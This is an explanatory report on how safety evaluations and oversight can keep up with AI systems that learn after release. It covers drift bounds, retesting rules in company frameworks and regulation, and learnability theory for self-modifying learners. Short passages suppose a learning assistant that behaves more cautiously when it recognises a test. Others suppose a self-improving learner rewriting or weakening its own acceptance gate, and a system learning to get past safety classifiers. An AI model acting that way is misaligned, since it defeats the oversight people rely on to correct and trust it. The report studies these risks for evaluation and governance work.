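The filtered models did well, however, when the researchers supplied the knowledge in the model's context. The researchers wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and let the models read the abstract before answering. A separate safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous topics, prevented models from using the abstracts. No combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both trained a model on the relevant text and supplied the abstract.

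The same models therefore lacked the knowledge after 10,000 steps of training but could use it after reading one paragraph. Anyone describing elicitation has to specify what the testers let the system read as well as how much they trained it. Any reader with the abstract could easily answer the open-book questions, so the result does not show that the filtered models could plan or carry out anything dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues also note that if a model can find such text with a search tool, a person usually can too.

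The attacks also took only about 17 hours on two graphics chips, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that a few thousand more training steps would cost an attacker very little. They expect good data to be harder to get, since the dataset and tests they used had cost their creators more than $200,000. A product that learns from its users may get its data free. Cursor's updates to its coding model use several times as many tokens as O'Brien and colleagues did, although hardly any of that material is likely to concern dangerous biology.

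### How companies set margins and decide when to test again

Judgement has largely replaced the numerical rules of the first company frameworks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original policy required safeguards for each level of ability and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The company also promised new tests every three months. In October 2024, a second version of the policy lengthened this interval to six months, because the shorter one had led to rushed elicitation. It required a full assessment when a model's effective compute had grown fourfold since the last one, or when six months' worth of better fine-tuning and elicitation methods had accumulated.

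Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has no numerical margin in its main rules. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of all its released models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. If it decides that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish such an analysis.

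One threshold in the policy has a different kind of margin, because Anthropic can meet it by prediction. It applies if the company observes or expects AI research that doubles the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of November 10, 2026, in which Anthropic determined that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

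OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covers new frontier models and significant changes to how people can use an existing one, such as a new option to fine-tune it. The first version, from 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Its later versions use an "alert threshold" meant to warn the company that a model could reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

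Companies have also applied a margin by adding safeguards before they were sure a model needed them. O'Brien and colleagues collected several examples from 2025. Anthropic turned on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people make weapons. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology. Google DeepMind warned that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro over the following months could reach a critical level.

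Most of these triggers depend on something the developer does, such as training a larger model or adding a feature. A new memory feature might count as a significant change under OpenAI's rules. But the developer does nothing comparable when one user's agent saves its five-hundredth note, even if that note makes a dangerous task possible. Regular reports would eventually cover the agent's underlying model, but their timing doesn't depend on how much any particular copy has learned.

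### Limits on how far a system may change

A limit on change would fill this gap by tying each new test to the system's learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay by the AI researcher Fazl Barez, illustrates the problem with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, testers find that CodeBot refuses to write malware and has limited ability to exploit known security flaws. After release, its weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions.

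Over the next six months, CodeBot works with security researchers who discuss vulnerabilities for legitimate reasons, and it gets better at exploiting those vulnerabilities. Users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, so it learns to refuse less often. It may also learn to recognise the style of a formal test and behave more cautiously during tests than in ordinary use. Nobody has attacked CodeBot or intended these changes, but the original test results no longer describe it.

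Barez proposes drift bounds, which would require a system to stay within a measurable distance of the version testers examined and automatically trigger new tests if it went too far. Test results would also expire at a stated point, called a validity horizon. Barez also suggests that developers could keep detailed logs of what the system learned and separate the parts that hold its safety behaviour from the parts that learn. Barez says none of these methods is fully developed.

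One difficulty is choosing the distance. A developer could measure how much the weights have changed. It could also put the same thousand prompts to the released version and the current one, and measure how much their answers differ. For either measure to guarantee anything, the developer would need a constant L such that

rise in ability ≤ L × d(z, z0)

If r is the part of the margin set aside for later learning, the developer could set the limit at Z = r / L. The larger L is, the less the system may change before its next test. Researchers have no dependable value of L for any large language model. An ability that none of the thousand prompts calls for could also grow without affecting the measured distance.

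Limits are easier to enforce for some kinds of learning than for others. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post in a series on agents that learn, distinguishes bounded, readable updates from unbounded, opaque ones. An update is unbounded if repeated learning can take the system arbitrarily far from the extensively tested version. It is opaque if people cannot tell what the system has learned by inspecting the update, as is usually the case with changes to weights. The post describes both distinctions as matters of degree.

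People can read plain-text notes, such as those Codex saves. Claude Code's automatic memory is also bounded in a limited sense, because the harness loads only part of a long memory at the start of a session. A developer that finds a dangerous note can delete it, as somebody deleted the converter on Wednesday. If a system learns by changing its weights, the developer can go back to an earlier version, but loses everything useful the system has learned since. But an agent or a user can also easily copy readable notes to another system that nobody has tested with them.

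The post describes it as somewhat unlikely that companies will release agents with unbounded, opaque updates to the general public. It says companies could plausibly use such agents internally and release tested snapshots of them fairly often, in which case the snapshot view would still largely hold for the public. This arrangement could break down if agents with readable notes turned out to be much less capable, because competitors would then have a reason to release agents with unbounded, opaque updates. The post also predicts that open versions with unbounded updates will appear once continual learning is widespread.

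### Approving changes in advance

Regulators have dealt with narrow systems that change after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets the maker of a medical device submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for this in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

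Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in X-ray images. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software on images from new scanners if the new version finds at least as many tumours in a fixed set of test images and raises no more false alarms. A version that also looked for broken bones would fall outside the plan. The plan limits change by listing the permitted changes and a test for each, so the company does not need a general measure of how far a new version is from the tested one.

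The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit and medical devices. These systems need an assessment before they go on the market and another after any substantial modification. Changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as a substantial modification if the provider determined them in advance and described them in its documents for the first assessment. Providers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into what the system learns from. These duties are not yet in force for most high-risk systems. An amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI that is part of products already under EU safety rules, such as medical devices (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

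Plans of this kind work for a tumour detector because its maker can foresee most of what the software might usefully learn. A full plan for a general agent would have to list future abilities that its maker cannot foresee. The maker could still specify how the agent may learn. For example, a plan might allow the agent to save notes about a user's files but require a new test before it can install software or change its own code.

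*When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) describes other ways existing rules could fail. Some laws single out models by the amount of computing used to train them, which becomes a poorer guide to ability if models improve afterwards. If each user's copy learns separately, there may eventually be as many models as users. Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Wilf-Townsend imagines an insurance agent who, through everyday use, unintentionally teaches a specialised tool to discriminate against clients. The agent caused the change but may have had no way to notice it, and the developer, who had the expertise, no longer controlled the tool.

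### Small changes with large effects

The most serious objection to drift bounds is that a system's abilities do not grow in proportion to its distance from the tested snapshot. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models went from knowing little to scoring well after reading a single abstract, while training on hundreds of millions of tokens had helped them much less. The agent with the instrument files improved similarly after reading a page of known readings. An even shorter note could give a system the address and password for a powerful tool.

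Changes to weights can have the same effect. Chan's February 2026 slides, *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, cite evidence that fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data can weaken a model's safety training. Chan also mentions that a small amount of web text was enough to make gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two open models, behave like a model that was never trained as an assistant. These examples concern a model's willingness to help more than its ability, but they are a reason not to assume that small updates are safe.

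Large changes can also be harmless. An agent might fill its folder with thousands of notes on how its user likes emails to sound without getting better at anything dangerous. If the limit were strict enough to catch the password, the developer would have to repeat its tests constantly for agents like this one.

Developers who accept the objection can still use distance as one of several triggers for retesting. They can also retest when the system gains a new tool, a new permission or access to a new kind of document, however small the change in its files. After every update, they can run a short test of the dangerous ability itself and reserve more intensive elicitation for systems whose scores begin to rise. Barez hopes that developers will eventually be able to check the system's internal structure after each update as well.

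Chan notes that current evaluations are too expensive to run continually, and that a model may adapt to the tests if it is repeatedly tested on them. Testers can partly address the second problem by copying the system in its current state, testing the copy and then deleting it, so that the original never learns from the test. This fails if the test questions or results end up in the original's later training data.

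Chan suggests a kind of test that takes fewer resources, which is to check that certain relationships hold even when the correct answers change. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, whatever the current laws are. Chan says that nobody has yet applied such tests to systems that learn continually, and that the tests would probably not be enough.

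### Learning after the safety measures

Developers now apply most of their safety measures before release. They filter the training data, train the model to refuse dangerous requests and test the result. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes this as a last-mover advantage, because the model learns nothing afterwards that could undo these measures. Developers lose that advantage when a system learns from its users. The system can learn from material that the developer filtered out, and a malicious user can supply that material one harmless-looking piece at a time, which is harder to detect than a whole dataset submitted for fine-tuning.

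Tests before release may also miss the effects of months of use. Testers can fill an agent's memory with invented notes, but according to the post they probably cannot reproduce a real history, in which each note depends on what the agent did because of earlier ones. This weakens the claim that elicitation imitates later learning. But in elicitation, testers aim directly at the dangerous ability, while ordinary users mostly want help with something else, so a determined attempt over a few weeks may get further than a year of office work. Nobody can say in general which effect is larger, and the answer probably depends on whether the ability needs many small discoveries or a single missing piece.

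Developers can still check a system after it has learned something new and before the changed version is used. Cursor already tests each update of its coding model before release, mainly for ordinary regressions, and a developer could add tests for dangerous abilities at the same point. The post suggests holding back an update until a monitoring system has approved the output it was learned from, and adding a little safety training before each new version is released. If the system stores what it learns as text, a filter can examine the stored text as well as what the system read. Classifiers that screen requests and answers during use also act after any learning, though a system that can see their results might learn to get past them.

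These checks are easiest to apply when everyone uses one central model. Chan asks what would happen if half the world's adults each had a personal assistant that kept learning about their lives. No company could repeat a full evaluation for billions of separate memories. It could test a sample of assistants, or only those that had gained a risky permission, but it would then have to examine private records of what people had told them. Wilf-Townsend raises the same concern about any rule that requires continuous monitoring of individual copies.

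## The view that the learner's capacity should be bounded

Some theorists would limit in advance what a learner can become, so that it does not have to be retested whenever it changes. If the range of possible versions is small enough, one large set of test cases gives a reliable score for every version in that range, including those that do not exist yet. The mathematics comes from statistical learning theory, which studies how many examples a learner needs before its results on them reliably predict its results on new cases.

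### What enough examples can guarantee

Suppose a company wants a program that labels invoices as genuine or fraudulent. A rule assigns one of the two labels to every invoice. The program selects a rule from some family, usually the one that makes the fewest mistakes on a set of labelled examples. The rule's measured error is the share of those examples it mislabels, and its true error is the probability that it mislabels a new invoice.

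A rule's measured error can be far lower than its error on new examples. If a family of rules includes one for every way of labelling the examples, one of them will have a measured error of zero even if the labels are random.

In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced a standard for learning that takes this into account, now known as probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In its general form, a family is PAC learnable if there is a learning method that meets the following condition. For any slack s and any failure probability δ, however small, some number of examples is enough to ensure that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

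true error of the chosen rule ≤ lowest true error in the family + s

The number of examples may depend on s and δ, but that number must be enough whatever kind of invoices the company receives. Theorists call such a guarantee distribution-free. The guarantee is only relative to other rules in the same family, so if the best of them gets 40% of invoices wrong, a learner that gets 41% wrong may have met the standard.

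Whether a family of rules is learnable depends on its VC dimension, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis introduced around 1970. A family shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling those points yes or no, some rule in the family gives those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family can shatter, or infinite if it can shatter arbitrarily large sets.

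Rules that answer "yes" to every number below some threshold can shatter any single number but not two, because no threshold gives "no" for the smaller number and "yes" for the larger. Their VC dimension is therefore 1, although there are infinitely many thresholds. Rules that answer "yes" inside an interval have a VC dimension of 2, because no interval gives "yes, no, yes" for three numbers in order.

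A family of N rules has a VC dimension of at most log₂ N, because shattering d points takes at least 2^d different rules. The number of adjustable parameters is a less reliable guide to VC dimension. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) describes a family with a single parameter θ and an infinite VC dimension. Its rules label a number x by whether sin(θx) is positive, and a suitable θ can produce any labels on well-chosen points. The VC dimension is infinite only if θ can have unlimited precision. A computer that stores θ in 64 bits can represent at most 2^64 of these rules, so their VC dimension is at most 64.

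A family of yes-or-no rules is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. If the dimension is d, the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to (d + ln(1/δ)) / s².

### Learners that can change their own family of rules

The standard theory assumes that the family is fixed before learning begins. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) extends the theory to learners that can change the family as they learn, and distinguishes five kinds of self-modification.

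| Kind | What the learner changes | Effect on the rules it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Its update rule, step sizes or stopping point | None; it searches the same family differently |
| Representational | The features, memories or formulas from which it builds rules | Can enlarge the family directly |
| Architectural | Its wiring, depth, tool routing or division into planner and checker | Can enlarge the family by making new rules expressible |
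| Substrate | The machine it runs on and how its memory works | None, unless the change alters what it can compute or store |
| Metacognitive | The procedure that proposes and approves changes | Filters which families it can reach |

The labels "algorithmic" and "architectural" matter less than how a change affects the family of rules the learner can express. Tuning the number of layers in a network is architectural because a deeper network can express rules that a shallower one cannot, whereas tuning a learning rate is algorithmic.

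In this model, the learner adopts a change only if it can prove that the change immediately raises its utility, a score it computes from the evidence it has so far. The idea comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Besides accuracy, utility might reward speed or a good result on a visible set of tests, so a change can raise utility and still make the learner worse at new cases.

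The reachable family consists of every rule available to the learner on release day or after any sequence of changes that its own policy would accept. Changes that the learner could make but would always reject do not count, so a stricter approval procedure can shrink the family even if nothing else changes.

### The learnability theorem

The central theorem is that the reachable family is distribution-free PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. It assumes that the examples are drawn independently from one fixed distribution.

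The proof that a finite K is enough uses a standard result. With m examples, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that measured and true error differ by no more than e for every rule in the family at once, where

e = c × √((K + ln(1/δ)) / m)

and c is a constant. Let b be the true error of the best rule. Its measured error is then at most b + e. If the learner picks the rule with the lowest measured error, that rule's measured error is also at most b + e, so its true error is at most b + 2e. More examples make 2e as small as anyone likes. The sequence of changes by which the learner arrived makes no difference, because the result covers every rule on every path.

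Conversely, if the VC dimension is infinite, no number of examples is always enough. For any m, the family shatters some set of 2m points. Suppose these are the only cases that ever occur, all equally likely, and label them by tossing a coin. Whatever the tosses, some rule in the family fits all the labels. After m examples, the learner has seen at most half of the points, and their labels carry no information about the rest, so on the rest it is wrong half the time on average. Its average true error is therefore at least 1/4. So for at least one labelling, the learner has a probability of at least 1/7 of ending up with a true error of 1/8 or more, even though a perfect rule was available.

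The theorem concerns the pooled family because limiting the family at each step is not enough. For example, a learner might hold only one rule at a time but be free to swap it for any other. Its family at each moment has a VC dimension of 0, since a single rule cannot give both labels to any point, but the pooled family contains every possible rule. The learner can therefore always swap to a rule that fits its current examples perfectly, so a perfect score on them is no evidence that it will do well on new ones.

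Pooling a limited number of families does much less harm than letting a learner keep inventing new ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a bound for the union of r families whose VC dimensions are all at most d. The bound grows only with the logarithm of r, so going from a thousand families to a million doubles the part that depends on r.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the proof mostly applies classical learning theory to a new object, the reachable family. The hard part of using the theorem is working out what that family is.

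### A curve with too many bends

Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger with a learner that labels numbers between −1 and 1 "yes" where a polynomial is positive and "no" elsewhere. Polynomials of degree d can produce any combination of labels on d + 1 points. They cannot alternate between "yes" and "no" on d + 2 points, because each changes sign at most d times. Their VC dimension is therefore d + 1. At each step, the learner picks an update rule from a fixed set and may then raise the degree by one if that increases its utility.

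Suppose the correct answer is "yes" for every number above zero. The learner has 20 evenly spaced examples, from −0.95 to 0.95, and someone has mislabelled the last one "no". A straight line that crosses zero at 0 gets only that example wrong, for a measured error of 5%. If the learner raises the degree to 2, the curve can turn back down and cross zero again at 0.9, which reduces the measured error to 0. But the new rule answers "no" to every number between 0.9 and 1, so if all numbers from −1 to 1 are equally likely, its true error has risen from 0 to 5%.

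Letting the learner choose from the menu of update rules is far less harmful than letting it raise the degree, because the choice of rule only affects how it searches among curves of a given degree. Raising the degree adds new curves. At degree 19, the learner can fit all 20 examples whatever their labels, so a perfect score on them would mean nothing. Capping the degree to suit the number of examples prevents this.

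A learner's capacity need not grow without limit. On a fixed set of 20 examples, a learner rewarded only for accuracy would stop growing once it had fitted them all. Wang and colleagues prove that capacity can grow without limit, but they assume that the learner's utility includes a bonus for capacity itself. A steady supply of new, partly mislabelled examples could have a similar effect. Wang and colleagues also compare the polynomial to a coding agent that keeps editing its tools and memories until it passes a visible set of tests. Each edit looks justified, but the range of programs the agent can reach may grow faster than the evidence for choosing among them.

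Some sets of rules with infinite VC dimension can still be learned in a weaker sense. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show this for the set of all polynomial rules, of every degree. A learner can come close to any particular polynomial, but the number of examples it needs may depend on which polynomial it is, so no single number is known in advance to be enough. The learner adds a penalty for complexity to each rule's measured error, so it moves to a higher degree only when the improvement in fit outweighs the penalty.

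### Two gates for every change

Wang and colleagues propose that a learner should adopt a change only if it passes two tests. The first uses a validation set, which consists of labelled cases that the learner did not train on. The new rule's measured error on this set must be lower than the old rule's by at least 2e + t, where e is again the largest likely gap between measured and true error, and t is the real improvement the designer requires. The second test requires the changed learner's family to lie inside a larger family, fixed in advance, that has a VC dimension of at most K.

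The term 2e allows for bad luck in both measurements, since the new rule may look better than it is while the old one looks worse:

true error of new rule ≤ measured error of new rule + e

≤ measured error of old rule − 2e − t + e

≤ true error of old rule − t

So, with high probability, every accepted change is a real improvement of at least t. The learner can use the same validation set for every decision because the value of e holds for all rules in the larger family at once. This works only if the designer chose the larger family, K and both margins without looking at the validation set.

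The required gain depends heavily on K. The table sets the constant c to 1 for illustration, with 95% confidence and t = 0.01.

| K | Gain required with 10,000 validation cases | Cases needed to accept a gain of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.08 | 130,000 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 10 million |

With K = 1,000 and 10,000 cases, a learner that starts by guessing at random could never change, because its error is about 0.5 and cannot fall by 0.64.

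The rule also limits how many changes a learner can make. Each accepted change lowers the true error by at least t, so there can be at most

(starting error − best error in the larger family) / t

of them. A learner that starts with an error of 0.30, when the best available is 0.10, can make at most 20 changes if t = 0.01. The validation test is even stricter. With K = 10, each change has to lower the measured error by 0.08, and a learner with a measured error of 0.30 can do that only three times before it runs out of errors to remove.

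Under this guarantee, the learner ends up close to the best rule in whichever smaller family it has reached. It may not find the best rule in the larger family, because it can get stuck in the smaller one when every available improvement is too small to pass the first gate.

Other gates are less demanding. In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) replace the Gödel machine's proofs with statistical evidence of improvement and spread a fixed allowance for mistakes over the whole series of changes. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) tested several gates on language-model agents that rewrote their own harnesses over 30 rounds, with up to 200 validation cases. The two-gate rule would be useless at that scale because it would require a gain of about 0.52 even with K = 10.

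When a gate accepted any change that raised the validation score, about 46% of the changes it accepted brought no improvement on separate test questions. Of two strict gates based on Wu and colleagues' method, one accepted nothing and the other accepted three changes across all the runs. Gao and colleagues' own gate tolerates small losses and limits the expected share of accepted changes that do serious harm, rather than the chance of accepting even one such change. About 3% of the changes it accepted failed to improve the agent.

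The practical benefit was smaller than these percentages suggest. Agents with the new gate finished an average of 24.8 percentage points above their starting scores, compared with about 23.6 for those with the permissive gate. The permissive gate's mistakes partly cancelled out, although they caused temporary drops averaging about five points.

### Counting what a store can hold

For agents that learn only by writing notes, there is a simpler bound. Suppose the weights and harness stay fixed and the only thing experience can change is a store of B bits. Each of its 2^B possible contents makes the agent follow one rule, so the agent has at most 2^B rules. For a family of N rules, a standard formula gives the number of independent examples that is enough to keep every rule's measured error within e of its true error, with probability at least 1 − δ:

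m = ln(2N/δ) / (2e²)

The formula also applies to tasks with more than two possible answers and to tasks scored on a scale from 0 to 1. A 1-kilobyte store holds 8,000 bits, so N = 2^8000 and ln N is about 5,545. With e = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, m is about 277,000. The other rows in the table use the same accuracy and confidence.

| What experience can change | Bits | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
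| 26 bytes | 208 | 7,400 |
| A 1-kilobyte store | 8,000 | 277,000 |
| A 25-kilobyte store | 200,000 | 6.9 million |
| A 1-megabyte store | 8 million | 277 million |
| 7.6 billion weights of 16 bits each | 122 billion | 4.2 trillion |

A company that limits its agent to 1 kilobyte could collect 277,000 labelled examples once and use them to score any later version, instead of collecting fresh examples for every change. It would still have to run each new version on the examples, since nobody can run all 2^8000 versions in advance.

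Any system with a fixed amount of storage, including the megabyte store and the 7.6 billion weights, has a finite VC dimension and so meets the condition in the learnability theorem. Whether the resulting guarantee is useful depends on the size of that dimension, because a large enough one would require trillions of examples.

A very small memory can also prevent learning. Wang and colleagues consider a learner that must find a threshold among the whole numbers, a family with a VC dimension of only 1. If its memory has a fixed number of states, it can distinguish only that many thresholds, but the correct one may be any whole number. For some distributions of cases, it will therefore keep making mistakes however many examples it sees. A designer who shrinks the memory to make scores more trustworthy may leave the learner unable to learn its task.

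### Trustworthy scores and dangerous abilities

These results establish when someone can trust a measured score. They do not establish which abilities a system could reach. For a reachable family F, a capacity bound supports the statement that

for every rule in F, measured error is close to true error

while someone deciding whether a system is safe to release needs to know that

for every rule in F, success at the dangerous task is below X

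A cap on capacity does not prevent a system from having dangerous abilities. A frozen system that writes working malware for anyone who asks follows a single rule, so its VC dimension is 0 and it would satisfy any cap. VC theory guarantees only that a modest number of tests would accurately measure its skill at writing malware.

A family can also have a very large capacity and contain nothing dangerous. A table that records whether each customer has paid can hold any combination of answers, so its VC dimension grows with every customer added, but it can only be used to look up payments.

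*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) shows how much ability a tiny change can add to a model. The researchers froze the 7.6 billion weights of an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and used reinforcement learning to train only 13 additional numbers, which took up 26 bytes. These numbers controlled a small adjustment to the weights throughout the network. The model's score on a set of school maths problems rose from 76% to 91%. In a second experiment, on harder material, training 13 numbers raised the average score on six maths tests from 40% to 50%, and training all 7.6 billion weights raised it only to 55%.

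Those 26 bytes can produce at most 2^208 different models, and about 7,400 examples would be enough to measure any of them to within 0.1. This is a small family by the standards of learning theory, but it includes a model that is much better at mathematics than the original. Since 26 bytes can't encode much mathematics, nearly all of the skill must depend on what the frozen weights already contained. Morris and colleagues also found that larger models needed smaller updates to get most of the benefit. If that trend continues, a cap on how much a system can change will become less and less useful for predicting what it can learn to do.

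A capacity bound can limit ability directly when the learner has few enough possible states to search. If an agent's only memory is ten on-off switches, it has 1,024 possible states, and testers could try the dangerous task in each of them. If its memory were 26 bytes, they could try the task in only a tiny fraction of its states. They would need another way to find the most dangerous ones, such as the elicitation that developers already use.

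Designers could also build a gate that judges danger instead of accuracy. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether such a gate can let a system keep improving forever while the total risk stays limited. Suppose the gate gives each proposed change a safety score, and the scores of safe and unsafe changes form two overlapping bell curves, one standard deviation apart. To keep the total risk to 1 over a million changes, the gate can have at most a one-in-a-million chance of accepting any given unsafe change. With a threshold that strict, it would accept only about 87 out of a million safe changes, so improvement would almost stop.

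Scrivens avoids this trade-off with a gate that accepts a change only after proving it safe, by showing that the changed system stays within a certain distance of a version already known to be safe. The proof uses the same kind of constant L as drift bounds, which links the size of a change to the size of its effect. On GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million weights, a gate of this type accepted about 35% of safe changes and no unsafe ones, provided that the estimates of L were right. Without relying on estimates, Scrivens could rule out accepting unsafe changes only for changes to about 17,000 numbers or fewer. The proof also needs a precise definition of "safe", which is much harder to write for "does not help with biological weapons" than for "does not hit an obstacle".

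### Changing data and large models

Wang and colleagues' theorems require the training and validation cases to be independent draws from the same distribution as the cases the learner will meet later. Released agents rarely work under these conditions. The invoice program may learn to catch one kind of fraud, and criminals may then switch to another. If the agent that converts instrument files passes 10,000 tests on one laboratory's files, the result does not cover a new instrument that the laboratory buys afterward.

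The agent's own behaviour also affects what it sees. A coding agent that becomes good at repairing databases will attract more database work, and what it does in one session can determine its task in the next. Wang and colleagues say that when data depend on earlier events or change gradually, other mathematical tools could replace the ones they use. Results from those tools would need their own assumptions, such as a limit on how fast the data can change, because without one the old cases might be no help in predicting new ones.

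The bounds are also too loose to use for models of realistic size. According to the formula for finite families, trillions of examples would guarantee an accurate score for every possible setting of 7.6 billion weights. Developers often get good results with far fewer, because training favours some settings over others and real data have regularities that the worst case lacks. Wang and colleagues accept this, and defend the cap as a condition for a guarantee that holds for any data. They do not claim that large models fail without one. A developer willing to assume more about its data could reasonably rely on a weaker guarantee.

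To apply the two-gate rule, a developer would also have to calculate a valid K for a real agent. This cap must cover the combined effect of everything the agent can change. A new memory and a new planner might each add little but together allow many new behaviours. Wang and colleagues leave open how to calculate a bound that holds for such combinations but is small enough that some changes can pass.

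### Who guards the gate

The two-gate rule gives no protection if the learner can rewrite it. Weakening the gate might even count as an improvement under the learner's own policy, because it would let through changes that raise utility. Wang and colleagues therefore make their guarantee conditional on "gate integrity". The gate must be unchangeable, or something outside the learner must enforce it, or every change to the gate must pass a test showing that the reachable family stays within the cap. They do not claim to have solved the resulting regress, in which whatever protects the gate must also be protected.

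*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same problem for language-model agents. An agent that revises the way it improves itself may relax its criteria for accepting changes or start trying changes it used to rule out. Anyone relying on a guarantee for the old procedure then has to check whether it still holds for the new one. The survey points to earlier theoretical work on how an agent could justify trusting a successor it cannot fully simulate. By Rice's theorem, a test that stopped every harmful rewrite would also reject some harmless ones.

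A simpler approach is to keep the criteria for accepting updates outside the agent's control. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes a design in which a new version must improve on held-out tests, meet a minimum safety score and not add too much risk. The new version may use only approved permissions, and the operator must be able to restore the previous one. The candidate version cannot alter the thresholds or tests because they are controlled from outside.

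Even with an external gate, the limit has to cover everything the agent can use. If a 1-kilobyte store contains a web address, the agent may be able to read a whole manual there, and whoever controls the page can change what the agent does without changing the store. The bound of 2^8000 rules no longer holds. To restore it, the designer would have to block access to outside material, or fix that material in advance and treat it as part of the harness.

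## The view that the ability to learn should itself be measured

A cap on capacity can make a learner's scores trustworthy, but it does not show how quickly the learner would pick up a new skill. Some researchers would measure that directly, reporting how efficiently a system gains skills as well as which skills it has at release. For example, two agents might both fail to convert an unfamiliar instrument's files in ten minutes, but one could learn the format in an afternoon while the other would need a month. That difference matters to anyone predicting what the agents will be able to do in a year.

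### Intelligence as efficient learning

The AI researcher François Chollet makes the best-known argument for this view in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argues that a high score on a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill at that task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and could probably have learned many other things too. A chess program may play better than any person yet be unable to learn anything else.

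Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, and the definition uses four terms. The scope is the set of tasks on which testers judge the system. Priors are the relevant information the system has before it starts on a task, and experience is the relevant information it takes in while learning. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that goes beyond what the training examples already cover, so it is zero for a task that only repeats them. In simplified form,

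intelligence = average over the tasks in scope of [weight × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)]

where the weight depends on the level of skill reached and the value testers place on the task. The full formula also averages over the different courses of training that could lead to that skill.

Suppose two agents reach the same standard on a task with a weight of 1 and a generalization difficulty of 0.6. Both needed experience worth 0.2, but the first started with priors of 0.1 and the second with priors of 0.4. The first scores 0.6 / 0.3 = 2 and the second 0.6 / 0.6 = 1. Nobody can calculate these numbers exactly, because Chollet defines them by the lengths of the shortest possible programs, which no general procedure can find. The formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests than as a way to calculate scores.

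Dividing by priors makes sense for comparing intelligence, but it can mislead someone deciding whether to release a system. Both agents in the example could do the task after the same amount of experience, yet the second gets half the score because it knew more at the start. If the task were dangerous, that lower score would not make the second agent safer to release. A release decision depends on how easily the system could gain the ability from its present state, which is closer to Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's notion of potential.

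### The same system with and without experience

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures learning by running each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once without. The benchmark has six domains, each with a sequence of related problems. The problems in a sequence share a hidden structure that a system can discover by working on them but could not have learned in training.

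In the database domain, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar collection of Amazon product reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and a correct answer scores higher if the agent used fewer queries. An agent that remembers where the electronics reviews are may need one query for a question that would otherwise take three or four. After question 20, a simulated migration changes some tables and columns, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

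| Domain | Problems | What a system can learn from earlier problems |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring radio signals | 90 scans | Which transmitters exist, including those now silent |
| Fixing software | 19 bugs in two projects | Where the main code is and how to run the tests |
| Predicting patient survival | 20 sets of data from five studies | Which traits affect survival from a fictional disease |
| Querying a database | 40 questions | How the tables are organised and what the columns mean |
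| Playing poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of three types of opponent |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 years | Growth rates for different products and cities |

Two or three experts in each field checked that the work was realistic and that earlier problems taught something useful for later ones. Asawa and colleagues also required every domain to leave plenty of room for improvement, since otherwise a strong model could score well without learning.

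Gain is a system's average reward with experience minus the same system's average reward when its memory is wiped before every problem. To compare domains with different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide this by the headroom, which is the most the system could have gained:

normalized gain = (reward with experience − reward without) / (maximum reward − reward without)

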